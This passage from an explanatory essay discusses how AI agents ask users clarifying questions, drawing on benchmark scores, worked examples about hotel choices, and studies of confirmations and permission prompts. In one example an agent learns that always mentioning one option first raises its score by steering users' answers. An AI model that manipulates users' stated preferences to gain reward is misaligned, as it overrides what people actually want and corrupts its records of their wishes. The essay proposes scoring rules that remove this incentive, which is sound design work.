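GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best plans for all three types of user, scoring 0.84 with experts, 0.68 with vague requesters and 0.66 with mind changers. But it asked the most questions of the users whose answers helped least. It clarified 1.4 requirements per question with experts but only 0.2 with vague requesters, or about one every five questions. The benchmark doesn't penalize questions, but a real user might give up long before the fourteenth round.

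An agent could track how much it learns from each question and switch to writing a draft when the answers stop helping. Chen, Zhong and colleagues didn't test this switch, but their results suggest that drafts are useful. Websites that GPT-5.6-Sol built directly from the short request scored 0.27. Writing its own plan first, without asking questions, raised the score to 0.38, and asking questions before writing the plan raised it to 0.66. The gains for games and apps followed the same order.

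The three user types differ in how they reveal what they want, but the benchmark fixes the correct plan in advance, even for users who change their minds. It therefore tests whether an agent can cope with vague or changing answers, but not whether it can recognise a false answer or help someone form a new preference.

### Limiting the agent's influence on preferences

If a question can change what the user wants, the agent should at least ask it neutrally, as in "centre or sea?" One hotel still has to come first, but the agent can vary the order to measure how much it affects the answers.

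Suppose 20% of users choose whichever hotel the agent mentions first, regardless of what they want. The share of users who say "sea" is 44% if the agent mentions the sea first and 24% if it mentions the centre first. The difference of 20 percentage points is the share of users who follow the order, and the agent can include it in its response model.

Once the agent has learned this, it would do best to always mention the centre first, because the answer is then worth 2.4 points instead of 1.6. But some users who want the sea would then say "centre", and the agent's records would understate how many users want the sea. To avoid this, the agent can keep varying the order for a small share of users.

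Varying the order only measures influence, so a designer also needs to limit what the agent gains from influencing users. One option is to score each question by users' preferences before and after it, and count only the lower score. In the earlier example, this lowers the leading question's score from 8.4 to 7.05, below the neutral question's 7.8, so the agent would ask the neutral question.

The limit also removes credit for some helpful changes. If a question reminds users how much they enjoy swimming and they make a better-informed choice of the sea, the agent gets no credit for it. A designer could make an exception for changes that follow from accurate information the user asked for, but somebody then has to judge which changes qualify. The designer also has to know what users wanted before the question. To find out, the designer could let a random group choose from a list of hotels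 before the agent says anything, although a list can influence people too.

### Reversible steps and clearer confirmations

An agent that can't tell how reliable its users are may do better by taking a step that it can undo. The earlier calculation with corrections, which assumed that 10% of answers were wrong, extends to any error rate $e$ below 0.3. If users correct a share $r$ of wrong bookings at a cost of 2 points each, the value of information is

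$$(0.3-e)(10-8r).$$

At an error rate of 20%, this is $1-0.8r$. Asking only broke even before, so any chance of a later correction makes booking at once better. The score from booking at once depends only on how often users notice mistakes in time, not on how accurately they answer questions.

Before a step it can't undo, the agent can ask for confirmation and state the consequences. "Book the beach hotel? It's 6 km from the centre and has no sea view" gives a user who misunderstood "by the sea" a chance to object. Such a question won't help the wedding guest, who would approve a hotel in the centre however clearly the agent described it.

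The study of clarifying questions by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a confirmation should be specific. Participants who later said they had noticed the exact mistake accepted the faulty part of the response 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. A general request to "check the details" may achieve little. The requirements stayed on screen throughout the experiment, so repeating them alone may not help much either. A message that states both the requirement and the fact that conflicts with it might work better, such as "You need the lock within a week, and this one takes two weeks to arrive." Zheng and colleagues didn't test such messages, and an agent that knew about this conflict should choose another lock anyway.

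Frequent confirmations also seem to wear out the user's attention, as Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggested. If one step in ten can't be undone, an agent that asks for confirmation only at those steps would show five prompts in a 50-step task, while an agent that asks at every step would show 50. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so making more steps reversible would probably prevent more harm than improving the wording of the prompts.
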